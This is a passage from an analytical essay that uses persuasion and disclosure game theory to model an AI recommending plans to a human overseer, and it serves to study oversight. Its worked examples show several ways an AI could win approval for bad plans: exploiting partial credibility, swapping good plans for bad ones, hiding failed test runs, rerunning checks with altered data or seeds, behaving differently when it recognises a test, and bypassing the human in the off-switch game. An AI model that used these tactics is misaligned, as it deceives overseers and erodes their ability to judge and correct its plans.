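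If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. In the equilibrium Lipnowski and Ravid construct, it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and in a third of the cases where it isn't. Out of 60 cases, it recommends reform 2 in 40, of which 30 are correct, and reform 1 in 20, all correct. After a recommendation of reform 2, the lawmaker thinks there is exactly a 3/4 chance that the reform is good, and passes it half the time. The think tank's expected payoff is then 1 from either recommendation, so it has no reason to depart from this strategy.

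Passing a reform is now evidence that it is good, because the lawmaker passes reform 2 in half the cases where it is good and a sixth of the cases where it is bad, a likelihood ratio of 3. A yes/no overseer with a prior of 0.3 can't do the same. She is willing to approve some of the time and reject the rest only when her belief is exactly 0.5, and her beliefs must average to her prior, so they can't all be 0.5.

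But the lawmaker's hesitation is wasteful. If he always followed the recommendation of reform 2, he would do just as well, since he is indifferent at 3/4, and the think tank's average payoff would rise from 1 to 5/3. He can't do this, because the think tank would then always recommend reform 2. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) proves more generally that, apart from exceptional cases, any cheap talk that affects the receiver's action leaves some possible gain unrealized when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state.

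An AI can also persuade without commitment when it offers several plans and doesn't mind which one the overseer approves. Lipnowski and Ravid show that a seller who has many equally promising products and cares only about making a sale does best by naming the best one.

This changes the result of the running example. Suppose the AI presents two unrelated plans, each with a 0.3 chance of being good, and names one. If either is good, it names a good one. The named plan is therefore good with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so the overseer approves it and rejects the other. The AI gets one approval from every pair. It would get none if it presented the plans separately. Her approval is informative, but she gains little from it. She is right about 51% of the named plans and 91% of the others, or 71% overall, compared with 70% if she rejected everything.

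This equilibrium is fragile because it holds only if the AI is exactly indifferent between the plans. If the AI even slightly preferred the first plan, it would name that one every time, and the overseer would go back to rejecting both. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) reports a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that, in a wide class of such games, no equilibrium that depends on this kind of trade-off survives if the receiver is slightly unsure of the sender's preferences. The paper itself examines games with two states in which the sender's preferences depend slightly on the state, and finds that only some equilibria survive.

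With many actions and possible states, it can be hard to work out whether the receiver can gain anything by listening to the sender. Babichenko and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. When the receiver has only two actions, a fast method finds the sender's best equilibrium.

### Shared goals and a narrow channel

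Costless messages can have awkward effects even when the AI and the human want the same thing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI that receives the same payoff as the human and can carry out a plan at once, wait for the human to approve or reject it, or switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that such an AI never has a reason to bypass a rational human who knows everything relevant. In the 2024 game, the AI and the human each see something that the other can't.

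In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code written for one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. The code for version 1 gains 3 on version 1 and loses 1 on version 2. The code for version 2 gains 5 on version 2 and loses 5 on version 1. All four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely.

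If the AI always waits, she approves only on version 2 and the average payoff is 1. If it runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code, the average is 1.75, so an AI that shares her goals will sometimes bypass her. But if it can first tell her which code it has, she can approve exactly when the code and version match. The average rises to 2, and the AI can always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer to the human without lowering their best joint payoff.

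If the channel is too narrow for the AI to report everything it has observed, the AI may defer less than it would with no channel at all. The table simplifies their example. The AI sees which of three plans it has, and the overseer sees which of four situations the hospital is in. All twelve combinations are equally likely, and a plan that nobody carries out has a payoff of 0.

| Hospital's situation | Payoff of plan A | Payoff of plan B | Payoff of plan C |
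|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

- With no messages, the AI does best by always waiting. The overseer approves only in situation 4, and the payoffs over the twelve combinations total 30.
- With two possible messages, the AI does best by using them for plans A and B and carrying out plan C without asking. The total is 39.5. If it always waited, two of the plans would have to share a message, and the total would be at most 39.
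- With three messages, the AI can identify every plan. It always waits again, and the total is 41.5.

Garber and colleagues can make the drop in deference as large as they like by making plans A and B rarer and raising the stakes of those plans to match. Their own table has 1 where the example here has 1.5. With 1, the two policies with two messages tie at 39, so the AI has no strict reason to stop waiting. Their example therefore needs a small change, such as using 1.5, to prove their claim.

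Bypassing the human raises the payoff that she and the AI share, so it isn't obviously harmful. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what people value, and that designers may have to give up some payoff to keep an AI deferential. Their model also assumes that asking the human carries no penalty and that she is perfectly rational. In the two-message case, an overseer who looked only at the requests she received would never see plan C.

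### How people and AI systems behave

In a laboratory test of Crawford and Sobel's model by Cai and Wang (2006), cited by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, human senders conveyed less information as interests diverged, but still more than the model predicts even in its most informative equilibrium. According to studies reviewed in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), people receiving messages also depart from the theory, sometimes giving biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little.

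An experiment by Lorè and colleagues shows that costless messages change what language models do. Four small models played ten-round games in pairs, either in silence or with each player sending a one-sentence message before every round. The 19,200 pairs covered four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models switched their choice between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages also raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. But the models had no private facts to reveal, so the experiment measures how they respond to messages, not how honest they are.

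Simple learning algorithms also reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, the sender keeps a running estimate of each message's payoff in each state, favours the messages with the highest estimates and occasionally tries others at random. The receiver knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally to it. The paper proves that when their interests coincide, any policy the sender settles on must be highly informative. With 21 possible states, the policy delivers at least 98% of the possible gain from information. In 1,000 simulated runs starting from babbling, the lowest result matched this bound.

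The paper proves that when the sender wants more than the receiver, play never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, provided the bias isn't tiny compared with the gaps between states. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same few messages for all high states. For lower states, it kept switching to the messages it had been using for slightly higher ones, and the receiver adjusted each time. Both sides earned more on average than in the best equilibrium, which for a bias of 0.1 has only two intervals.

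This result depends heavily on the receiver always knowing the sender's latest policy. The paper conjectures that communication would be less informative if her knowledge were out of date, as a human overseer's probably would be if the AI were updated often.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models on Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model received the true number, its bias and the payoff rule, and wrote a short message to a receiver. The study covered eight models, five levels of bias and 200 numbers for each combination of conditions, producing 39,569 messages. A statistical procedure estimated the number from each message. The informativeness score runs from 0, when messages reveal nothing, to 1, when they reveal which twentieth of the range contains the number. The scores in the last column leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its replies.

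| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Informativeness of that equilibrium | Informativeness of the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact reports | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models usually reported the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Instructing the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

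Some of the models could play the equilibrium when told how many intervals to use. The four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may not have worked out the intervals themselves, because the formula is standard and was probably in their training data. When the prompt specified more intervals than any equilibrium has, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly ignored that number and named the correct intervals, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

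The benchmark is weak evidence of honesty, because honest models got a better payoff than vague ones would have. The statistical receiver learned to subtract each model's exaggeration, so a model with a bias of 0.12 lost about 0.014 by revealing everything, and would have lost about 0.050 by naming the two equilibrium intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues make the same point and propose testing models next in a setting where vagueness gives the better payoff.

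An overseer who didn't know the bias couldn't subtract it, so she would automate 0.12 more than she should, which is what the AI wants. Even so, her average loss would be about 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium, so she would be better off believing these exaggerated reports than receiving the vague ones the theory predicts. Her loss is small because the sender in the benchmark wants a share close to the right one. An AI that gains from every approval has no such reason to keep its exaggeration small.

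## When the AI's reports are only partly credible

In the running example, the AI wins approval for 60 plans in 100 if it has to follow a policy the overseer knows, and for none if it can say anything. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) connects the two cases with a single number, the sender's *credibility*, which is the probability that a report follows the announced policy. The paper's example is a central bank that usually publishes its own findings but sometimes gives in to the government. An AI could be in a similar position if its developer had tested its reporting in most situations but not all.

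Writing c for credibility, the game has four steps:

1. The AI announces an official disclosure policy.
2. Chance determines whether the plan is good.
3. With probability c, the message follows the official policy. Otherwise the AI looks at the plan and sends whatever message it likes.
4. The overseer reads the message and approves or rejects the plan. She doesn't know whether the message followed the policy.

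She knows c and the official policy. If c is 1, this is the commitment model, and if c is 0, it is cheap talk.

### The running example at different levels of credibility

Suppose c is 0.8 and 30 of 100 plans are good. The AI is free to choose its message for 14 of the 70 bad plans, and it recommends all 14. The overseer will accept at most 30 bad plans among the AI's recommendations, because any more would push her posterior below 0.5. Under the official policy, the AI can therefore recommend only 16 of the other 56 bad plans. The AI makes up for its lower credibility by announcing a more honest policy, and the overseer still approves 60 plans, half of them good.

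When c is 4/7 (about 0.57), the AI is free to choose its message for 30 bad plans, and it recommends all of them. This uses up the whole allowance, so the official policy has to be completely honest. Below 4/7, even an honest policy can't persuade the overseer to approve. If c is 0.5, for example, the AI recommends 35 bad plans along with the 30 good ones, so her posterior is 30/65 (about 0.46) and she rejects everything. Her approvals fall from 60 to zero as soon as c drops below 4/7.

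| Credibility | Bad plans the AI's official policy recommends | Plans she approves | Her decisions that are right | Her decisions that are right if the official policy is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 7 | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 2 in 7 | 60% | 70% | 86% |
| 4/7 | none | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | makes no difference | 0% | 70% | 70% |

The last column assumes that a developer or regulator writes the official policy and requires honesty. The overseer then benefits from every increase in credibility above 4/7. If the AI writes the policy, it uses any extra credibility to recommend more bad plans, and the overseer gains nothing from it.

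The AI can't soften the collapse by using several favourable messages. As in cheap talk, they would all need the same chance of approval. When credibility is below 4/7, at least one of them would leave the overseer's belief below 0.5, where the chance of approval is zero, so it would have to be zero for all of them.

For other priors and thresholds, the lowest credibility at which she approves anything is 1 minus the false approval rate of a fully committed AI. With a threshold of 0.9, that rate is 1/21, so c must be at least 20/21, or about 0.95. Credibility also limits how informative an approval is. An AI that always wants approval recommends every bad plan when it is free to choose its report, so the likelihood ratio of approval is at most 1/(1 − c). If c is 0.9, an approval can multiply the odds that a plan is good by at most 10.

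Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a collapse occurs at some prior and some level of credibility whenever the sender benefits from commitment. It rarely happens right at full credibility, because that requires a receiver who won't take the sender's favourite action unless she is certain that some state is false. An overseer who approves only plans she is certain are good meets this condition. She approves 30 plans in 100 if c is exactly 1 and none if c is 0.999.

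The collapse does not hurt the overseer in the running example, because she is right 70% of the time with or without it. She does worse if she overestimates c. Suppose she thinks c is 0.8, and the AI announces the policy that suits 0.8, but c is really 0.5. The AI then recommends 75 plans, of which 30 are good. If she approves them all, she is right only 55% of the time, compared with 70% if she rejects everything.

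Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019), in an earlier version of *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, let credibility depend on the state. They find that a sender trying to win over a population most wants its reports to be protected from its own influence when the news is bad. In the running example, the AI recommends good plans whether or not it is following the policy, so only its credibility about bad plans matters. An overseer deciding where to check the AI's reports should therefore concentrate on kinds of plan that often turn out badly.

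### When lower credibility helps the overseer

Lipnowski and colleagues also find that a less credible sender can leave the receiver better off. In a version of their leading example adapted to an AI, a hospital's overseer can reject a scheduling plan, run a small pilot or adopt the plan everywhere. A good plan gives her 3/4 as a pilot and 1 if she adopts it everywhere, a bad plan gives her −1/4 or −1, and rejecting gives her 0. She therefore rejects when her belief that the plan is good is below 1/4, runs a pilot when it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and adopts the plan everywhere when it is above 3/4. The AI gets 0 if she rejects, 1 if she runs a pilot and 2 if she adopts the plan everywhere. Half of all plans are good.

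Suppose there are 120 plans, 60 of each kind.

- *With c = 1*, the AI recommends full adoption for 45 good plans and 15 bad ones, and a pilot for the rest. The overseer is at 3/4 after the first message and 1/4 after the second, and follows both. Her total payoff is 30, which she could also get by piloting every plan without reading anything. The AI earns 180.
- *With c = 2/3*, the same policy would fail. The AI would add so many bad plans to the "full adoption" group that only 62.5% of it would be good, and she would only run pilots. The AI does best with an honest official policy. It then recommends full adoption for all 60 good plans and 20 bad ones, which puts her at exactly 3/4, and she rejects the other 40. Her payoff rises to 40 and the AI's falls to 160.
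- *With c below 2/3*, no policy can persuade her to adopt a plan everywhere. The AI reveals nothing, she pilots every plan, and she is back at 30.

Lipnowski and colleagues call the improvement *productive mistrust*. It depends on the fully credible AI having bad news it prefers to hide. That AI sends its "pilot" message for 45 bad plans and 15 good ones, and the overseer would reject the 45 if she could identify them. When its credibility falls, the AI has to reveal some of this bad news to keep its best message convincing.

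An overseer who can only approve or reject gets no such benefit. When a committed AI sends the "reject" message, she already knows for certain that the plan is bad, so the AI has no more bad news to reveal. Lower credibility changes the official policy but not the mix of plans she approves, until it falls so low that she stops approving plans.

Even with three options, the overseer gets this benefit only when c is in a narrow range. In the hospital example, her payoff starts to rise when c falls below 3/4 and drops back to its old level when c falls below 2/3, so she would need to know c very accurately to aim for that range.

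### Tampering that leaves the totals unchanged

An overseer often can't see how an AI chooses its messages but can count how often it sends each one. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2021) studies a sender who can secretly depart from its announced policy as long as the overall share of each message stays the same. For example, a school that publishes its grade distribution can't give everyone an A unnoticed, but it could give the A's to the wrong students.

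Their first example has the same numbers as ours. A seller has 100 cars, 30 of them high quality, and the buyer will only buy a car that is at least 50% likely to be high quality. If the seller can commit to a policy, his best one is to pass the 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones. He earns 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. If he instead passes 60 bad cars and fails all the good ones, the buyer still sees 60 passes, and the seller's payoff rises from 120 to 150, so a buyer who understands this buys nothing.

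Lin and Liu then change the sender to a school that gains 2 from placing an able student and 1 from placing a weak one. The school would lose by placing weak students instead of able ones, so its announced policy is credible and it does as well as it would with full commitment.

The AI in the running example gains equally from every approval, so it gains nothing by swapping a good plan for a bad one in its recommendations. Lin and Liu show that when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, committing to how often it sends each message can replace committing to the whole policy. The overseer could tell the AI that she will ignore its recommendations if it recommends more than 60 plans in 100. Recommending all 30 good plans and 30 bad ones is then an equilibrium.

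This equilibrium relies on the AI not caring which 60 plans it recommends. Suppose it gains slightly more from bad plans, perhaps because it benefits from wider access to the hospital's systems and plans that grant this access are bad for the overseer. It would then recommend 60 bad plans and no good ones. An overseer who kept trusting it would be right about only 10 plans in 100, so she should ignore its messages.

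If the overseer can hold the AI to a total number of recommendations, even a slight concern for quality makes the AI's policy credible, because it gives the AI a reason to keep the good plans among those it recommends. Without a fixed total, a slight concern for quality makes no difference.

Counting the AI's recommendations works best when there are many plans and the overseer knows what share of them is good. With 100 independent plans, chance typically moves the count by about 5 in either direction. If the share of good plans changes over time, she can't tell whether a rise in recommendations means better plans or a less honest AI.

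### When deception has a cost

In Eilat and Neeman (2023), *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, the sender can always depart from its policy, but misleading the receiver lowers its payoff by a number α times the distance between the belief its message produces and the belief the correct message would have produced. A lie that nobody believes therefore carries no penalty. For an AI, the penalty might come from training or from losing the overseer's trust in later decisions.

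In the running example, suppose that an approval is worth 1 to the AI and that "reject" means the plan is certainly bad. If the AI sends "approve" when it should send "reject", it raises the overseer's belief from 0 to some level q and pays αq. It has no reason to do this if αq is at least 1, so its recommendations must be convincing enough that q is at least 1/α. Eilat and Neeman work through a case like this with a prior of 1/4. With a prior of 0.3 the results are:

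| Cost of deception α | Plans she approves | Share of approved plans that are good | Her decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 1.25 | 37.5% | 80% | 92.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 50% | 70% |

The overseer does best when α is 1, and higher values make her worse off. If α is 2 or more, she can trust the AI to follow even a noisy policy, so the AI chooses the noisy policy that gets 60 plans approved. If α is 1, the AI can resist the temptation to lie only if its recommendations are completely reliable. Here a weaker commitment helps an overseer who has just two options, which can't happen when credibility is a fixed probability.

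For α between 1 and 2, this result depends on which equilibrium the two sides play. In another equilibrium, only half of the plans the AI recommends are good, and the overseer approves some of them at random. The AI gets the same approval rate, but the overseer is left at 70%.

The AI's approval rate falls gradually as α falls, whereas in the model of Lipnowski and colleagues it can drop suddenly. When α is below 1, the overseer is indifferent between approving and rejecting after a recommendation. She approves with probability α/2, which is just low enough that the AI gains nothing by lying. If she always approved when indifferent, the AI's approval rate would drop from 30% to zero as soon as α fell below 1.

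Deception costs also help when the AI wants only a little more than the overseer. In the automation example, where the AI wants the right share plus 0.05, a cost of α has the same effect as reducing the AI's bias by α/2. Without a cost, the AI's messages can distinguish at most three intervals. With α = 0.05 they can distinguish four, and with α = 0.1 the AI reports the exact share.

### What could bind an AI

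Commitment requires that the AI's disclosure policy be fixed and that the overseer know it.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds to any input. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* cites deploying a model version with fixed weights as an example of commitment. *Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2023) lists algorithms and AI among possible sources of commitment, along with institutions, contracts and reputation.

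Fixed weights only partly meet the first requirement. The response also depends on the instructions, documents and tools that the model receives, which the developer or the user can change without changing the weights. More importantly, a model with fixed weights might have learned to write whatever wins approval in each case, just as a chess program with fixed code chooses each move after seeing the board. Such a model would follow a fixed rule and still recommend all 100 plans.

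The overseer can test the AI's policy, even if she can't read it off the weights, by giving the AI plans that she already knows are bad. If it recommended 3 in 7 bad plans, the most she can accept with a threshold of 0.5, it would reject six in a row less than 5% of the time. Six correct rejections are therefore fairly good evidence that it recommends bad plans less often than that. With a threshold of 0.9 she would need 62 correct rejections in a row, and with 0.99 she would need 691. These figures assume that the AI treats test plans like real ones. If it can recognise a test, its answers show only how it behaves when tested.

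A developer might publish a document describing how its AI should report good and bad news. The overseer can learn the intended policy from this document, as she does from the announcement in the first step of the credibility model, but not how often the AI follows it. She still has to estimate c from other evidence, and the developer may revise the document or the AI.

**Audits.** An auditor can raise c by correcting a random share of reports before the overseer sees them, or raise α by investigating afterwards and penalising false reports. If the auditor checks 5% of reports, α is 1 only if the penalty for a fully believed false report is worth 20 approvals. It isn't clear what such a penalty would be for an AI that its developer has stopped training.

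Audits enforce honest policies more easily than noisy ones. If the policy is to recommend only good plans, a single bad plan that the AI knowingly recommended proves a violation. If the policy is to recommend 3 of every 7 bad plans, the same finding doesn't prove a violation, and the auditor has to compare the AI's actual rate with the policy's over many plans.

Researchers might be able to examine a model's internal computations for signs that it is recommending a plan it has judged to be bad. Suppose such a method caught 80% of false recommendations and never flagged a true one. Even if the AI recommended all 100 plans, the overseer could approve the 30 good ones and 14 of the 70 bad ones, and she would be right 86% of the time. If the method caught fewer than 4 in 7 false recommendations, she would go back to rejecting everything. She would need to know the catch rate, and a rate measured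 on one model may not hold for the next.

### The argument over commitment models

The case for commitment models is strongest when a developer sets a model's general way of reporting in advance and then deploys that version to many users. Similarly, Little defends the commitment assumption for partisan media because an outlet's owners don't dictate each story but give general guidance that amounts to deciding how often to lie when the news is bad. He also thinks the assumption can suit a sender who commissions a study whose result the receiver is certain to see.

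Little adds that the conclusions are at least partly robust to imperfect commitment, because a sender who might sometimes deviate can commit to lying a little less. In the running example, the AI's approval rate stays at 60% when c is above 4/7, but the conclusions fail below that. Overseers with strict thresholds tolerate much less deviation. One with a threshold of 0.9 stops approving once the AI departs from its policy in more than 1 case in 21.

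Other defences look for mechanisms that reproduce the effects of commitment. Work reviewed by Little shows that repeated play with feedback, private costs of lying or a reputation for keeping promises can bring a sender close to its commitment payoff. Little warns that such results can justify assuming commitment in a model without showing that commitment explains why real persuasion works. An AI that reports honestly because it expects to be checked next week may stop when it expects no more checks, while a committed one would not.

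The assumption that the receiver knows the policy is harder to defend. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, the user knows the conversation rule of every AI she consults, but people using deployed models rarely do. An AI could also follow its reporting policy exactly while running extra tests in secret. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that uncertainty about a sender's ability to do this can reduce what the sender gains.

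Little's broader criticism is that the insights from commitment models are mainly technical. He finds that searches for "Bayesian persuasion" return almost entirely theoretical papers, while searches for "costly signaling" and "cheap talk" return many empirical ones. He adds that commitment helps a sender mainly when the receiver acts only above some threshold of belief and the sender has a good idea of the receiver's prior and threshold. An AI that proposes plans to a review board with published standards may meet these conditions, but an AI that advises thousands of strangers with different thresholds is closer to the case where he thinks commitment isn't much help.

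He challenges proponents to name a clean and widely applicable insight that comes from these models. He suggests the trade-off between sending favourable messages often and keeping them persuasive, but notes that models without commitment have it too. His challenge is about explaining how people actually persuade each other, but an overseer can also use the models to work out the most that an AI could gain by persuading her. That limit protects her only if she is right about how the AI reports, so she would do better to measure how often it recommends bad plans than to decide whether it counts as committed.

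## When the AI picks which checkable evidence to show

Suppose the AI can still withhold evidence but can no longer fake or alter it, because the overseer can check everything it shows her, such as a test log on the hospital's own servers or code she can run herself.

Drug companies often choose which checkable evidence to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* notes that they hide or delay trial results more often than they falsify them, and that falsification usually brings harsher penalties. It cites a study of 4,209 trials with results due at the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, which found that only 40.9% met the one-year deadline.

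### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie about it, but he can be vague or say nothing. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, so he can do no better than tell them the number.

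Economists call this argument *unraveling*. To apply it to an AI, suppose the overseer gives the AI's project a percentage of a computing budget equal to the project's expected score on a test. The score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the AI has seen it.

1. Suppose the AI shows only scores above 50. Hidden scores then average 25, so a silent AI gets 25% of the budget.
2. An AI with a score of 40 gets 25% if it stays silent and 40% if it shows the score, so it shows it.
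3. Once the AI shows every score above 25, hidden scores average 12.5, so an AI with a score of 20 shows that too.
4. The same reasoning applies again and again until the only score left to hide is 0, and hiding that gains the AI nothing.

The overseer learns every score, although the AI wants as much of the budget as it can get and has made no commitment. An AI with bad aims would disclose as much as one with good aims, so she learns about the project from the disclosure but nothing about the AI's values.

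### What unraveling requires

Grossman assumes that sellers can't lie, that buyers can check and understand every claim at negligible cost, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from vague claims. He gives the example of a doctor who would have to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain his work on ulcers. The doctor could easily claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could check it. An AI's strongest evidence might similarly be too technical for its overseer to use.

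Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, but notes that it requires the stronger assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An overseer can check a test log without being able to check that no other log exists.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If an AI ran 20 tests and showed its best five, the lowest of which scored 70, the overseer would assume that the other 15 scored 70 or less.

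Selecting which facts to show can help a reader with limited time if the selector shares her aims. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that picks which facts about a case a person sees. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes, picking up to ten facts for each home cut the modelled reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. Each fact shown is still true if a language model picks it, but Guo and Spiess add that a selector with different aims could still deceive by leaving out the most relevant facts. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, find that people can sometimes benefit even when a firm or political campaign selects what they see, depending partly on how wary they are.

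Disclosure costs can also make the argument fail, because an AI with a middling score may not find the score worth disclosing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that uncertainty about these costs can lead senders to systematically disclose unfavourable news. An overseer who sees an AI volunteer bad news therefore shouldn't assume it is disclosing everything.

Yes/no approval also weakens the argument, because step 2 relies on a higher score always earning the AI more. Suppose instead that the overseer approves any plan whose expected score is at least 60. For every plan that scored 20 or more, the AI proves only that the score was at least 20. Scores from 20 to 100 average 60, so she approves 80 plans in 100, though only 40 of them scored 60 or more. An AI whose plan scored 90 has no reason to reveal the exact score, because she approves the plan anyway.

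In another equilibrium, she reads "at least 20" as exactly 20. The AI then has to prove that a plan scored at least 60 to get it approved, so she approves only the 40 plans that did. Each reading is consistent with how the AI responds to it. She would benefit from announcing in advance that she will read every vague statement as the worst score it allows.

### When the overseer doesn't know what the AI has

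Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, the sender may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can pretend to have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) likewise finds, across several models, that unraveling fails when the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none.

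The budget example shows this if there is only a 75% chance that the AI has a test score. The overseer gives a silent AI some share T of the budget, and the AI hides any score below T. The right value of T is about 33. Out of 100 projects, 25 have no score and would average 50, and another 25 have hidden scores below 33, which average about 17. Together these 50 projects average about 33, the share she gives them.

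The AI hides scores below 100 × s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of the probability that it has no score.

| Chance that the AI has a score | Scores it hides |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | below 9 |
| 96% | below 17 |
| 75% | below 33 |
| 36% | below 44 |

Even a 1% chance that the AI has nothing to show lets it hide the worst 9% of scores. The AI can hide less if the overseer can find out whether a score exists, even if she can't see it. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that a firm withholds less as investors become more likely to know whether it has information. In the 75% case, if the overseer had a 50% chance of seeing a record of whether the AI ran the test, the AI would hide scores below 23 instead of 33.

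With yes/no approval, the damage depends on what she does when the AI shows no evidence. Suppose the AI can prove a plan's quality half the time, whether the plan is good or bad. If 30% of plans are good, she rejects plans that come without proof. Out of every 100 plans, she rejects 15 good ones and approves no bad ones. If 70% are good, 35 good plans and all 30 bad ones come without proof. Since 54% of these are good, she approves them, and so she approves every plan, including 15 that the AI can prove are bad.

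### Hidden search

An overseer may also know that the AI has run tests but not how many. Suppose a good plan passes a certain check 80% of the time and a bad plan passes it 5% of the time. If the AI runs the check once and reports the result honestly, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 80/5 = 16 and raises the probability that a plan is good from 0.3 to 0.87.

Now suppose the AI runs the check n times and shows the overseer one pass if it gets any. A good plan yields at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.2ⁿ, and a bad plan with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

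| Checks the AI runs | Good plans with a pass to show | Bad plans with a pass to show | Likelihood ratio of the pass | Share of these plans that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 87% |
| 2 | 96% | 10% | 9.8 | 81% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 23% | 4.4 | 65% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 40% | 2.5 | 52% |
| 14 | almost 100% | 51% | 1.95 | 46% |
| 60 | almost 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 31% |

Every pass in the table is genuine. With a threshold of 0.5, the overseer needs a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3, so she should approve if the AI ran ten checks and reject if it ran eleven.

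If the AI ran 60 checks on every plan and she thought it ran one, she would approve 97 plans in 100. She would believe that 87% of those were good, but her decisions would be right for only 33 of the 100 plans. She could detect this by counting the passes, since only about 27 or 28 plans in 100 would pass if the AI really ran one check on each.

A little hidden search slightly improves her accuracy, but a lot of it reduces her accuracy. If the AI runs one check, she is right about 90.5% of plans. If it runs two, she is right about 92%, because some good plans that fail the first check by bad luck pass the second. If it runs ten, she is right about only 72%. But if she saw all ten results and approved plans with at least four passes, she would be right about 99.9%. The extra checks produce useful evidence, but the AI hides the failures from her.

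If she can't see the failures, she can ask for more passes. Suppose she knows that the AI can run up to 60 checks, and she requires six passes. Almost every good plan can meet this requirement, but only 8% of bad plans can, so the likelihood ratio is about 13. This works only if she has a good idea of how many checks the AI can run. If it could run only five, she would reject every plan.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent of each other, given whether the plan is good. An AI gains nothing by repeating a check that always gives the same result, but it could get new chances to pass by changing the test data, the random seed or the measure of success.

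### Can hidden testing replace commitment?

The AI in these examples can't change the check. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) let the sender design its own tests. The sender can run at least one test, and only it knows the maximum number. It sees the results and chooses which ones to show the receiver. Arieli and Stewart prove that if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, there is an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as one who can commit. In the running example, that means 60 approvals in 100.

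For example, suppose the AI is equally likely to be able to run one test or ten. It designs a test that every good plan passes and a bad plan passes 12.4% of the time. It runs this test as many times as it can and shows one pass if it gets any. With one run, 12.4% of bad plans get a pass, and with ten runs 73% do. On average, 3 in 7 bad plans get a pass, the same as under the committed AI's policy. After seeing a pass, the overseer therefore believes the plan is good with probability exactly 0.5, and she approves. She rejects if the AI shows a result from an easier test, so it has no reason to use an easier one.

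Taken at face value, a pass in this test has a likelihood ratio of about 8, but the ratio falls to 7/3 once she accounts for the hidden runs. The AI has to use a test that looks more convincing than a committed AI's would, and she is still right 70% of the time.

The result depends on the chance that the AI can't run any test. Arieli and Stewart show that the sender can reach its commitment payoff only if this chance is no higher than the lowest rate, across the states, at which the committed policy leads to the sender's least preferred action. In the running example that rate is zero, because the committed AI gets every good plan approved. If the AI has nothing to show for one plan in ten, it can get at most 54 plans in 100 approved. The overseer must reject plans that come without evidence, since otherwise the AI would hide every bad result, so at most 27 good plans and 27 bad ones are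 approved.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, the sender first runs a test in public and can then run more in private, up to a limit that only it knows. No equilibrium gives the sender its commitment payoff if the receiver is uncertain enough about this limit and the sender would gain by selectively disclosing more after its best public test.

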